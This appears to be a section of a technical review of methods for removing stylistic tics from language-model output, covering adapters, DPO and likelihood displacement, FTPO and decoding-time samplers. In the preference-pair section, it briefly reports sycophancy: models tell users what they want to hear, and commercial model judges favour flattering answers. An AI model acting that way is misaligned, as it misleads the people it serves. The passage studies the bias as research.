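Chakravorty built training pairs from 487 paragraphs in about 36 scientific papers that one author had written or co-written. Three small models from different families each paraphrased every paragraph, which produced 1,461 pairs with the paraphrase as input and the original as target. A program then made about half of the inputs sound more artificial, for instance by changing "use" to "utilize". It also dropped a few words or swapped some letters in about 30% of them.

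Chakravorty trained rank-8 adapters for four sizes of Qwen2.5 and tested them on 219 pairs from 73 paragraphs. The three paraphrases of each paragraph stayed together in either the training set or the test set, so that a model could not score well by reproducing an original memorised in training. The main score runs from 0 to 1. Its largest component, at 40%, is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target author wrote the text, and another 25% measures how closely the content matches the input. Five chatbots also rated a sample of the texts from 0 (completely human) to 10 (completely AI-generated).

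| Model size (parameters) | Training time (minutes) | Main score | Chatbots' AI rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10 | 0.694 | 6.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.691 | 5.8 |
| 3 billion | 36 | 0.691 | 4.9 |
| 7 billion | 68 | 0.695 | 4.5 |

The main scores in the table come from outputs in which the model always chose the most probable token. They hardly change with model size, so a model small enough to run on a laptop scores about as well as a larger one. But the result is weaker than the scores suggest, because the classifier gave the rewrites only a 51 to 53% probability of being the author's work, close to its dividing line. Chakravorty concludes that the adapters were better at removing signs of AI editing than at recovering a personal style.

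Even the evidence that the adapters remove those signs is somewhat weaker than it appears. Listed machine phrases fell by roughly half on average, but the list includes the words that Chakravorty's program had inserted, so the adapters were partly reversing substitutions they had been trained to reverse. Most of the phrases are also fixed expressions such as "in essence", so the results don't show whether an adapter could rewrite a sentence pattern such as "This is not a course. It is a journey".

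On average, the chatbots rated the author's paragraphs 3.5, the machine paraphrases 6.9 and the rewrites 5.3. Rewriting closed nearly half the gap, but the ratings cover only eight source paragraphs. One judge, Mistral, rated freely generated AI text as more human than the author's own writing. Chakravorty collected no completed human ratings and did not compare the adapters with the same models without adapters or with prompting alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the adapters.

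One of Chakravorty's demonstrations shows clear content drift. The input passage said that the sentence about the quick brown fox was "not intended to describe a real wildlife observation" and had typographic and teaching uses. The smallest model deleted the quoted disclaimer, which removed part of the meaning, but left in tics such as "In essence" and "utilized". The largest model kept the disclaimer and removed the stock openings. Average content similarity over three demonstration passages was 0.94 for the smallest model and 0.93 for the largest, so the average did not reflect this difference.

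A rewriting adapter has several advantages over one that generates the answer. It can edit text from a commercial model whose weights are secret, and it can process a whole sentence before changing any of it. The user can also compare the rewrite with the original and restore anything the rewrite dropped.

However, InMyStyle's model receives only the paragraph, not the question that prompted it, so it can't distinguish corrections that answer something the user said from those that don't. To do that, a rewriting adapter would need the conversation as well as the draft, and training pairs that show when to keep a correction.

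## Optimising on preference pairs

A preference pair marks one answer as better than another, so it can show a model that a plain answer is better than one with the denial-and-upgrade construction. Supervised fine-tuning only gives the model answers to copy, without marking any as bad.

The main argument for this approach is that, if preference tuning rewarded a tic, correcting the preferences stops the model from acquiring it, whereas an adapter trained later has to undo it. Boggia recommends adding pairs that favour calibrated phrasing to the main preference stage, to offset raters' liking for confident emphasis. He likens the tic to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because in both cases training rewards whatever impresses a rater. Peng and colleagues found that the Mandarin "not X, but Y" appeared more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, which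 gives some support to the premise that preference tuning rewards such tics.

Boggia considers this more invasive than an adapter because it changes the model everyone uses. Training an adapter on the same pairs limits that risk. With both methods, the result depends on how training turns a preference pair into weight changes, and DPO has a known weakness in that step.

### How DPO uses a pair

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a score $r$. The gap between two scores determines how often a rater should prefer the chosen answer $y_w$ to the rejected answer $y_l$:

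$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. DPO does without the reward model by taking the score from the language model itself. As Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain, the score depends on how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the *reference model*, a frozen copy from before training. The loss is

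$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $x$ is the prompt. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move. With a large $\beta$, a small change in probability already counts as a large gap in score, so training has little reason to go further.

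Suppose that both answers start with a log-probability of −10, or about 1 in 22,000. Neither has moved from the reference, so the gap is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. After some training with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen answer is at −12 and the rejected one at −20. Then

$$0.1 \times [(-12 + 10) - (-20 + 10)] = 0.8, \qquad -\log \sigma(0.8) \approx 0.37$$

The loss has almost halved, even though the chosen answer is now about 7.4 times less likely than before training ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). This happens because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and the rejected answer has become about 22,000 times less likely.

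### When both answers become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the chosen answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the probability the two answers lose must go to answers outside the pair. Displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

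A style tic could easily survive displacement by reappearing in another phrasing. Suppose the rejected answer is "This is not a course. It is a journey" and the chosen one is "The course lasts six weeks". Training might make both rare while "More than a course, this is a journey" becomes common. The loss would not reflect this change, because it depends only on the two answers in the pair.

Razin and colleagues found severe displacement even when each answer was a single token. They trained models on one prompt at a time, each a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among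 the tokens that became more likely.

Their explanation starts from how a model computes logits. The model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a token's logit is high when its vector points in the same direction as the model's current activations. A DPO step moves the activations towards the chosen token's vector and away from the rejected token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, so subtracting one from the other can cancel most of what makes "No" a negative answer. The remaining direction may match the vector for "Yes" better.

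For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's activations, the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the activations used to predict each token of the chosen and rejected answers. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen answers lost more probability when scores were higher, and became more likely when scores were lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

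This could be a problem for style correction, because a good style pair expresses the same content in two ways. Razin and colleagues also noticed that the rejected answer in high-scoring pairs was often longer than the chosen one, as it is when the chosen answer is made by deleting a needless denial from the rejected one. Whether style pairs score high is an open question, but a developer can check by running the model over the data once before training.

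Displacement may harm style less than it harms mathematics and reasoning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that displacement is harmful in those areas because only a few answers are correct. A plain sentence, by contrast, usually has many acceptable alternatives. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that much displacement is benign.

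Their most alarming result came from using DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, which lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The two answers in each pair were very similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, both were refusals, so most of the training pushed the model away from one refusal and towards a slightly better one.

### Keeping the chosen answer likely

Razin and colleagues restored the intended effect by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards making the chosen answer more likely, also prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports that an SFT term largely prevented chosen answers from becoming less likely. The SFT term seems a sensible default for style work because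 it trains the model on the plain answers.

Pipano and colleagues instead changed the loss. SquaredPO divides $\beta$ by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its reference probability. In the worked example, the chosen answer has fallen to about 0.14 of its reference probability, so its $\beta$ would rise from 0.1 to about 0.74, strengthening the pull back towards the reference.

SquaredPO was tested against DPO by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in every later epoch, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, but only 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's win rate stayed close to 51%.

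After the first epoch, DPO did about as well as SquaredPO, so stopping early would have avoided most of the damage. The quality comparison also covers only one dataset and one model. Other corrections have had mixed effects. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) modified several preference losses with a correction meant to preserve the chosen answer. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the correction raised the average score on four reasoning and knowledge tests by 1.9 points with DPO but lowered it by 1.4 points with another loss, DDRO. None of these experiments measured a style tic.

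### Boggia's DPO pilot

Boggia's first attempt at an adapter used DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic sentences and plain paraphrases. The model learned to favour the plain version in the training pairs, but in new Italian texts the emphatic construction became more frequent, rising from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Boggia concludes that the model learned to rank the pairs but not to write more plainly.

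Displacement could produce this result if the probability lost by both versions went to other emphatic sentences. Boggia doesn't report how likely the plain paraphrases were before and after training, so this is a guess. The rise may also be noise. He gives no significance test, and the density before training was 60.3 in this evaluation but 75.4 in the evaluation of his successful SFT adapter, a larger difference than the rise he attributes to DPO.

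The two pilots can't show that SFT is the better objective, because Boggia changed several things between them. He trained the DPO adapter at rank 16 on an earlier set of 570 pairs, and the SFT adapter at rank 32 on 797 pairs. A fair comparison would use the same pairs, adapter configuration and evaluation prompts for both objectives. It would also include more than one value of $\beta$, since he reports only 0.1.

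### Training only the token where a tic begins

Paech and colleagues designed *Final Token Preference Optimisation* (FTPO) to suppress tics while changing the model as little as possible. FTPO trains on the single token where an unwanted pattern would begin, rather than comparing whole answers. Their backtracking sampler supplies the data. Each time it detects a banned pattern, it records the text so far, the token that started the pattern and several plausible replacements.

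In one example, a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected next token is "Elara", and the chosen ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Using several chosen tokens matters because a model trained to prefer only "Nadia" could overuse that name instead.

The first part of the FTPO loss makes the chosen tokens overtake the rejected one. For a chosen token $c$ and rejected token $r$, let $\Delta_c = z_c - z_r$ be the difference between their logits, and let $m$ be the lead that the chosen token should reach. Then

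$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \log(1 + e^{m - \Delta_c})}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{m - \Delta_c}{m}, 0, 1\right)$$

The clamp keeps the weight $w_c$ between 0 and 1. The default lead is 2. If "Elara" starts two points ahead of "Nadia", then $\Delta_c = -2$, the penalty is about 4.0 and the weight is 1. The weight starts to shrink once the two scores are equal. It reaches zero when "Nadia" is two points ahead, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as "Elara", and this part of the loss then stops pushing the two tokens apart.

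DPO has no such cut-off. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same four-point change in the gap between the two logits would lower its loss only from 0.69 to about 0.51, so training would keep widening the gap.

The other two parts of the loss tie the logits to their original values:

$$L_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max(|z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\ 0)^2, \qquad L_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} (z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}})^2$$

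$T$ contains the chosen and rejected tokens, and $N$ the rest of the vocabulary. The tie on $T$ lets each logit move by up to $\tau$ (0.5 by default) in either direction without penalty, while the tie on $N$ penalises any movement. The full loss adds the three parts, with a weight of 0.05 on the $T$ tie and 0.4 on the $N$ tie in the published settings.

Paech and colleagues apply these ties to logits because probabilities depend on one another. When "Elara" becomes less likely, all other tokens become more likely, even if their logits haven't changed. A penalty on changes in probability would then change the logits of unrelated tokens to compensate.

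### FTPO and DPO compared

Paech and colleagues used FTPO and DPO to train rank-256 adapters on the last layers of Google's gemma-3-12b, with the same single-token data for both methods. Training stopped at 85% preference accuracy, the share of chosen tokens that the model ranks above the rejected one. The researchers tried lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns.

GPT-5 scored 1,000 stories per condition for writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored long stories of about 30,000 tokens. Lexical diversity is a calculated measure of how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model set at 100. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

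| Model | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Lexical diversity | Long-form score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 51.3 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 | 47.5 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90.2% | 67.3 | 97.7 | 49.4 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 | 52.3 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
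| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 | 36.6 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 80.6% | 58.2 | 81.9 | 34.8 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 | 26.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO removed more of the banned patterns than DPO and kept writing quality almost unchanged. DPO lowered writing quality by 5 to 13 points (6 to 15 in the paper's prose). With 8,000 patterns, however, the two methods removed almost the same share, so FTPO's advantage there was that it changed little else.

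FTPO may also weaken the model's other abilities. With 2,000 patterns, the model lost 3.1 points on MMLU and 3.8 on long-form writing, but with 8,000 patterns it lost nothing on either. If FTPO steadily damaged knowledge or long-form writing, we would expect losses at 8,000 patterns too, so these differences could be noise.

Both quality scores come from language models, which is a concern because Peng and colleagues found that model judges favour at least one tic. The GPT-5 rubric mostly covers visible faults, such as spelling errors, broken formatting, incoherence and repetition, where a model's preferences probably matter less than in a judgement of style. The fall in lexical diversity under DPO was measured without a judge. It also fits the *squeezing effect* described in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), in which DPO shifts probability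 from most answers to the one that was already most likely. Still, human readers haven't confirmed the quality results, and Paech and colleagues call for a test with human readers.

The settings also put DPO at a disadvantage. In a separate test, DPO's writing quality held up only until preference accuracy reached about 40%, and the runs in the table continued well past that point, with $\beta = 0.1$. With 1,000 banned patterns and $\beta = 1.0$, DPO lost less than 1% in quality and still removed 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. More carefully tuned DPO therefore looks less effective than FTPO at removing patterns, but not especially damaging to quality.

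FTPO worked about as well on Mistral-Small-3.2, where it removed 89.5% of 1,000 patterns. Llama-3.3-70B was harder to train without causing repetition, so Paech and colleagues restricted the adapter to the final layer, which produces the logits. With this restriction, the reduction was only 66.4%, and writing quality fell from 64.3 to 63.2. They report no DPO results for either model.

To see which parts of the FTPO loss matter, the researchers changed one setting at a time on gemma-3-12b, this time aiming for a preference accuracy of 95%.

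| Setting | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Average change in rejected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.5% | 67.9 | −3.9 |
| Required lead raised from 2 to 16 | 98.2% | 19.6 | −7.0 |
| No tie on chosen and rejected tokens | 94.5% | 39.7 | −8.3 |
| Tie on chosen and rejected tokens eight times stronger | 55.9% | 69.7 | −1.5 |

With the required lead at 16, the cut-off hardly ever applied, and the model ended up repeating single words. This model also removed more banned patterns than any other, so a developer who looked only at suppression would have picked it even though it was broken. The stronger tie reduced the patterns less, which suggests that FTPO could be used to bring them down to the human rate rather than eliminate them. The developer would have to train several times to find the right strength.

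It's unclear how well FTPO handles sentence constructions. The published settings for the 2,000-pattern list cover 1,000 single words and 1,000 sequences of two or three words. They also contain search patterns for "It's not X, it's Y", but the researchers left these switched off. A name's first token largely determines the rest of the name. To prevent "This is not a course", however, FTPO would have to discourage a word such as "not" before the model has written the rest of the sentence, and the same word begins many ordinary denials. The preceding text may show whether a denial is needed as a correction, but the sampler's data doesn't label which denials are needed.

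### How far the DPO results generalise

Boggia tested DPO on a few hundred sentence pairs, and Paech and colleagues tested it on single tokens taken from fiction. A developer correcting the preference data for a whole chatbot would instead train on very many complete answers to all kinds of requests. DPO at that scale can evidently change how often a model uses a construction, since Peng and colleagues found that one construction became more frequent at the DPO stage in two model families. No one has tested whether corrected pairs would reduce a construction's frequency by as much.

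Comparisons on other tasks also suggest caution about ranking the methods. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained several sizes of Qwen 2.5 on school maths problems with the same software and settings. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT reached 54.4% accuracy and DPO 49.1%. At 7 billion, DPO reached 83.9% and SFT 76.4%, barely above the untrained model's 75.8%. Maths accuracy provides little direct evidence about style, but the reversal with model size is a good reason not to rely on one small pilot.

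Li also compared 20 versions of the DPO loss at the smaller size, including several designed to keep the chosen answer likely. None was significantly better than the ordinary version after correcting for multiple comparisons. At that size, none of the five main training methods changed the average score on three general reasoning tests by more than 0.3 points. This makes it less likely that DPO inevitably damages a model's other abilities, a conclusion the Gemma results might suggest.

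The closest positive evidence comes from research on personal writing style. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models to write Amazon book reviews as a particular user would, with other users' reviews as the rejected answers. DPO scored higher than OPPU, another personalisation method, on METEOR (0.323 against 0.290) but lower on ROUGE-L (0.152 against 0.178). Both metrics measure overlap with the user's real review, and neither measures whether the reviews contained fewer tics.

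### Correcting the model that labels the pairs

Training on preference pairs teaches a model the labeller's preferences. Developers often use a reward model or another language model as the labeller, whose labels can favour the habits the developer wants to remove. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*.

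The comparison required pairs of answers that differed in only one of these features. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by turning prose into a list, and then rewrote that version to remove the exaggeration. Both answers in the pair were therefore rewrites, so rewriting itself wouldn't distort the comparison. Four reward models and three commercial language models chose between the answers, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

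The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the longer version in 60.1%. Their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases across all five features, and in more than 50% for vagueness and jargon. The commercial models chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and a similar rate for the reward models.

Part of the bias may come from the human choices used to train the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn such a pattern as a shortcut and apply it where people wouldn't.

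To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added *counterfactual* pairs to the training data, in which the exaggerated version is always the rejected one. Further training on these pairs reduced conflict with human judgements from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, held steady.

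For some habits, matching human raters' preferences is also the wrong goal. The reward models' scores conflicted with people's preferences least often over lists, in about 15% of cases, because people liked the lists too. A reward model that matched its raters perfectly would still encourage more lists than people use in their own writing. Length is easier to correct directly because a program can measure it exactly. R-DPO, a variant of DPO, adds an explicit length penalty, according to *InSPO* (2025).

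Counterfactual pairs could also target the bias towards "not X, but Y" that Peng and colleagues later found in most of the reward models they tested. A developer would add an unneeded correction to a good answer and mark the new version as rejected. As with an adapter's training data, some pairs should keep a necessary correction in the chosen answer.

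## Controlling word choice during generation

Decoding-time control changes how a model chooses words without changing its weights. It takes effect immediately, can vary between requests, and can be switched off. Correcting the preference data, by contrast, helps only after another training run, and the result applies to everyone who uses the model. With decoding-time control, a company could suppress "tapestry" in its marketing copy and allow it in its museum guides using the same model.

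This approach also needs less access than training does. The program that picks the next token needs the model's scores for the most likely candidates, but not its weights or training data. Yang and Klein (2021) add in *FUDGE* that the same program can work with a newer model if both models split text into the same tokens. People using a chat window usually can't see the scores, so the approach mainly suits providers and people who run open models.

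### Logit bias and token bans

The simplest control adds a fixed number $b$ to a token's logit. This *logit bias* multiplies the token's odds by $e^b$. A small negative bias makes a token such as "Elara" less likely, and a bias of −100 effectively bans it.

Style tics are words and phrases, but the bias applies to tokens. If "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also rules out every other word that starts with that token. Banning "atonic" instead would come too late, because the model would already have written "cat" in a sentence that calls for "catatonic".

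Constructions are even harder to control. Boggia mentions biasing the tokens that often start a correction, such as "not just", "rather" and the Italian *anzi*, but he did not test this and considers it brittle because a paraphrase easily avoids those tokens. Banning "not" would prevent "This is not a course", but also "Do not take these tablets with alcohol".

Paech and colleagues tested token bans on gemma-3-12b with a bias of −100. They consider the method unusable with 2,000 banned patterns. With 8,000, the writing-quality score given by GPT-5 fell from 67.8 to 28, and the stories contained severe repetition, spelling errors and incoherent passages. Thousands of patterns begin with many different tokens, including pieces of ordinary words, so a long list blocks much of what the model needs for normal prose.

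A fixed bonus can do similar damage. Yang and Klein raised the logits of topic-related words to keep GPT-2 on topic, but the model often just repeated those words, and human raters scored its fluency at 2.50 out of 5. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) tested a more elaborate bias, adding a target corpus's word-sequence statistics to the logits, and found that it imitated the corpus's style less well than a prompt did.

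Some samplers change token probabilities without using a list of unwanted words. Paech and colleagues explain that XTC removes the most probable tokens above a threshold, and DRY blocks sequences that have already appeared several times in the current text. Neither targets phrases that a model overuses across conversations. For example, DRY would not block the name "Elara" if it appeared once in each of a thousand stories.

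### Predicting how the text will turn out

A fixed bias ignores the context. A classifier can take it into account by estimating, for each candidate token, how likely the finished text is to have a wanted property $a$. The program multiplies this estimate by the model's own probability for the token:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \times P(a \mid x_{\le t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the candidate token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $x_{\le t}$ is that text followed by the candidate token. The program then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

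Suppose the text so far is "This is", and the finished answer should contain no needless correction. The model gives "not" a probability of 40% and "a" a probability of 60%. The classifier estimates a 10% chance that the answer will avoid a needless correction if the next word is "not", and an 80% chance if it is "a". Multiplying the model's probabilities by these estimates gives 0.04 and 0.48, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 lowers the probability of "not" to about 8%. If the user's question called for a denial, a good classifier would give "not" a higher estimate, and the model could still use it.

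Calculating that estimate exactly would require considering every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ways to write the next ten. Three early systems approximated the estimate in different ways.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which uses a very small classifier or a list of words to recognise the desired property. At each step, PPLM calculates how to change the model's stored activations to make the property more likely. It makes 3 to 10 such changes, then computes new probabilities for the next token. It also pulls these probabilities towards the original model's, because the text would otherwise soon become unrealistic. Setting the strength to zero restores the original model.

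GeDi uses a second, smaller language model as a guide. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained the guide to write in either a wanted or an unwanted style. The program compares how likely the text is in each style. If both styles are equally common to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wanted} \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P_{\text{wanted}}(x_{\le t})}{P_{\text{wanted}}(x_{\le t}) + P_{\text{unwanted}}(x_{\le t})}$$

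A text with a probability of 0.001 in the wanted style and 0.004 in the unwanted one has an estimated 20% chance of being in the wanted style. The comparison cancels out whatever the two styles share. For example, a guide trained on positive and negative film reviews favours words such as "cinematic" in both styles, so it can make other kinds of text more positive without filling them with film vocabulary.

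GeDi is also much faster than PPLM because it scores the whole vocabulary by running the guide once in each style. Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for GPT-2 XL alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM.

FUDGE uses a classifier that predicts the label of a finished text from an unfinished one. Yang and Klein trained it by cutting labelled texts off at every possible point and giving each fragment the full text's label. To save time, the classifier assesses only the language model's 200 most likely next tokens. In a poetry test that required a ten-syllable line ending in a rhyme for "fear", FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

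Yang and Klein's translation experiment is closer to style correction. They used FUDGE to make English translations of informal Spanish conversations more formal. The average probability that a translation was formal, as estimated by a separate classifier, rose from 0.45 to 0.51. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference translations, rose from 17.0 to 18.0. When they instead passed the finished translations through a style-transfer model, formality reached 0.96 but BLEU fell to 7.9, because the rewriting lost much of the meaning. FUDGE kept the meaning but changed the style only a little, and it can't guarantee that a finished text has the wanted property.

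Boggia suggests using a classifier for needless corrections in any of these three systems, but did not try it. The classifier would need consistent labels, which his annotators struggled to provide.

### Guided decoding since 2025

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, considered all continuations at once. They trained a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of text simple enough for a program to add up the probabilities of all its possible continuations exactly, to imitate the language model. They then fitted a classifier that gives every token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights.

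Weng and colleagues tested TRACE mainly on toxic language. They compared it with DPO on GPT-2 Large, generating 25 continuations of each prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 25.4% to 2.6% with either method. DPO reduced the variety of the continuations, measured as entropy, from 52.1 to 39.5, while with TRACE it was 52.5. Generation with TRACE took about 1.1 times as long as without it, and fitting the classifier for a new property took at most about ten seconds.

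This is good evidence that guided decoding can match preference training without narrowing the model's output, at least for toxicity. But many style tics, unlike toxicity, don't depend heavily on individual words. TRACE's classifier multiplies one weight per token, so word order doesn't affect the score. "This is not a course. It is a journey" and "It is a journey. This is not a course" get the same score.

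TRACE's role-playing test also suggests that the method mostly changes vocabulary. When asked to define freedom as Thor, the guided Gemma-2B model began to talk about Loki and Odin, which fit the character, but it didn't offer much of a definition.

Most other recent work guides the model with a reward instead of a classifier. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), these methods multiply the model's probability for a token by $e^{wr}$, where $r$ is the reward for the text so far and $w$ is a weight. If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimate, this becomes

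$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \times P(a \mid x_{\le t})^w$$

With $w = 1$, this is the rule that FUDGE approximates, and Krause and colleagues used a higher weight to strengthen GeDi's effect. The newer methods mainly differ in where the reward comes from. According to *TARo* (2026), the earlier method GenARM trains a second language model on preference pairs and uses its token probabilities as rewards. TARo adds a small component that sets how much influence the second model has at each token. *UniARM* (2026) continues a line of work that combines several preferences at generation time, so an operator could weigh plain style against friendliness, for example.

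Like PPLM, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses gradients, the calculations that show which changes would raise the reward, but it intervenes at only a few positions in the text.

Guidance can also make the model worse. *LLMdoctor* (2026) argues that a large model guided by a small reward model imitates the small one, which limits it to the small model's ability. An ordinary reward model might also increase the use of "not X, but Y", since most of the reward models that Peng and colleagues tested favoured it. An operator who wants to reduce that construction would first have to train a reward model that doesn't favour it.

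### How the backtracking sampler works

For a known phrase, a program doesn't need to predict anything. It can wait until the phrase appears and then go back. Paech and colleagues' sampler works as follows:

1. The model writes as usual, and the program searches the text for banned words, phrases and sentence patterns.
2. When it finds a complete match, it deletes the text back to the first token of the match.
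3. It lowers the probability of that token at that position.
4. It discards implausible candidates and draws again from the rest.
5. If it draws the same token again, it lets the pattern stand and ignores it in later checks, which prevents an endless loop.

Waiting for the complete match solves the problem with "catatonic", because the model can write "cat" freely and the program intervenes only if "atonic" follows. However, repeatedly going back slows generation considerably, especially with long lists.

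The ban strength $s$ determines how far the probability falls:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

This has the same effect as applying a logit bias of about $-23s$ at a single position. The sampler discards implausible candidates using a rule called *min-p*, which removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the banned list. The model begins "The art of Tapestry". "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next most likely candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to $0.99 \times 10^{-2} = 0.0099$. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", below the example's min-p threshold of 10%, so "Tapestry" is the only candidate left and the essay can keep to its subject.

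The same calculation with other ban strengths gives different results:

| Ban strength | New probability of "Tapestry" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | "Tapestry" is the only candidate |
| 0.3 | 0.00099 | Both remain, "Tapestry" about twice as likely as "Mural" |
| 0.4 | 0.000099 | Both remain, "Mural" about five times as likely as "Tapestry" |
| 0.5 | 0.0000099 | The sampler discards "Tapestry" |

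The sampler thus allows a banned word when the context leaves hardly any alternative. Paech and colleagues also tested this by explicitly requesting banned phrases in prompts.

This safeguard is much weaker for sentence constructions. Suppose a doctor's assistant program has written "The pain is", and the next word is "not" with probability 40% or "coming" with probability 30%. The model picks "not" and continues "from your back, but from your hip". The sampler detects the pattern and returns to "not". With $s = 0.2$, the probability of "not" falls to 0.4%, about 1% of the probability of "coming", so the sampler discards it. The patient may have needed that correction. A sentence can nearly always continue without "not", so the presence of another plausible word is weak evidence that the reader doesn't need the denial.

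### Suppression and judged quality

On gemma-3-12b, Paech and colleagues tested the sampler with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. It removed 100% of them, and GPT-5 scored the resulting stories slightly higher than the original model's. With the same lists, FTPO removed 83 to 92%.

Perfect suppression is unsurprising, since a full-strength ban doesn't allow the listed patterns. *Don't Say It!* (2026) found a similar result when language models played Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain other words. Without any restriction, 24.7 to 34.0% of the descriptions followed the rules, depending on the model. When a program blocked the forbidden words during generation, compliance was nearly perfect.

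The quality result is more informative, because token bans with equally long lists ruined the text. Paech and colleagues found a similar pattern on 96 prompts from another creative-writing test. This pattern suggests that models usually have an acceptable alternative to an overused phrase if the program intervenes in the right place. But GPT-5's scores mostly reflect visible faults, so they don't show whether people would enjoy the stories more.

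In a separate test, Paech and colleagues used the sampler to suppress "not X, but Y" constructions, which they detected with five *regular expressions* (search patterns with variable parts). One matches "not" or a contraction such as "isn't", then up to 120 characters, then a new clause starting with a word such as "it" or "they". When a pattern matches, the sampler returns to the word that began the denial. With these patterns, the small open model qwen3-4b, which had overused the construction, produced no detectable instances.

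That result shows the sampler can act on a construction with no fixed wording, which has not yet been shown for FTPO. However, if the researchers counted with the same expressions that triggered the sampler, the count had to be zero. They report no quality scores for this test and don't say how many of the removed corrections were needed.

### What a search pattern can't catch

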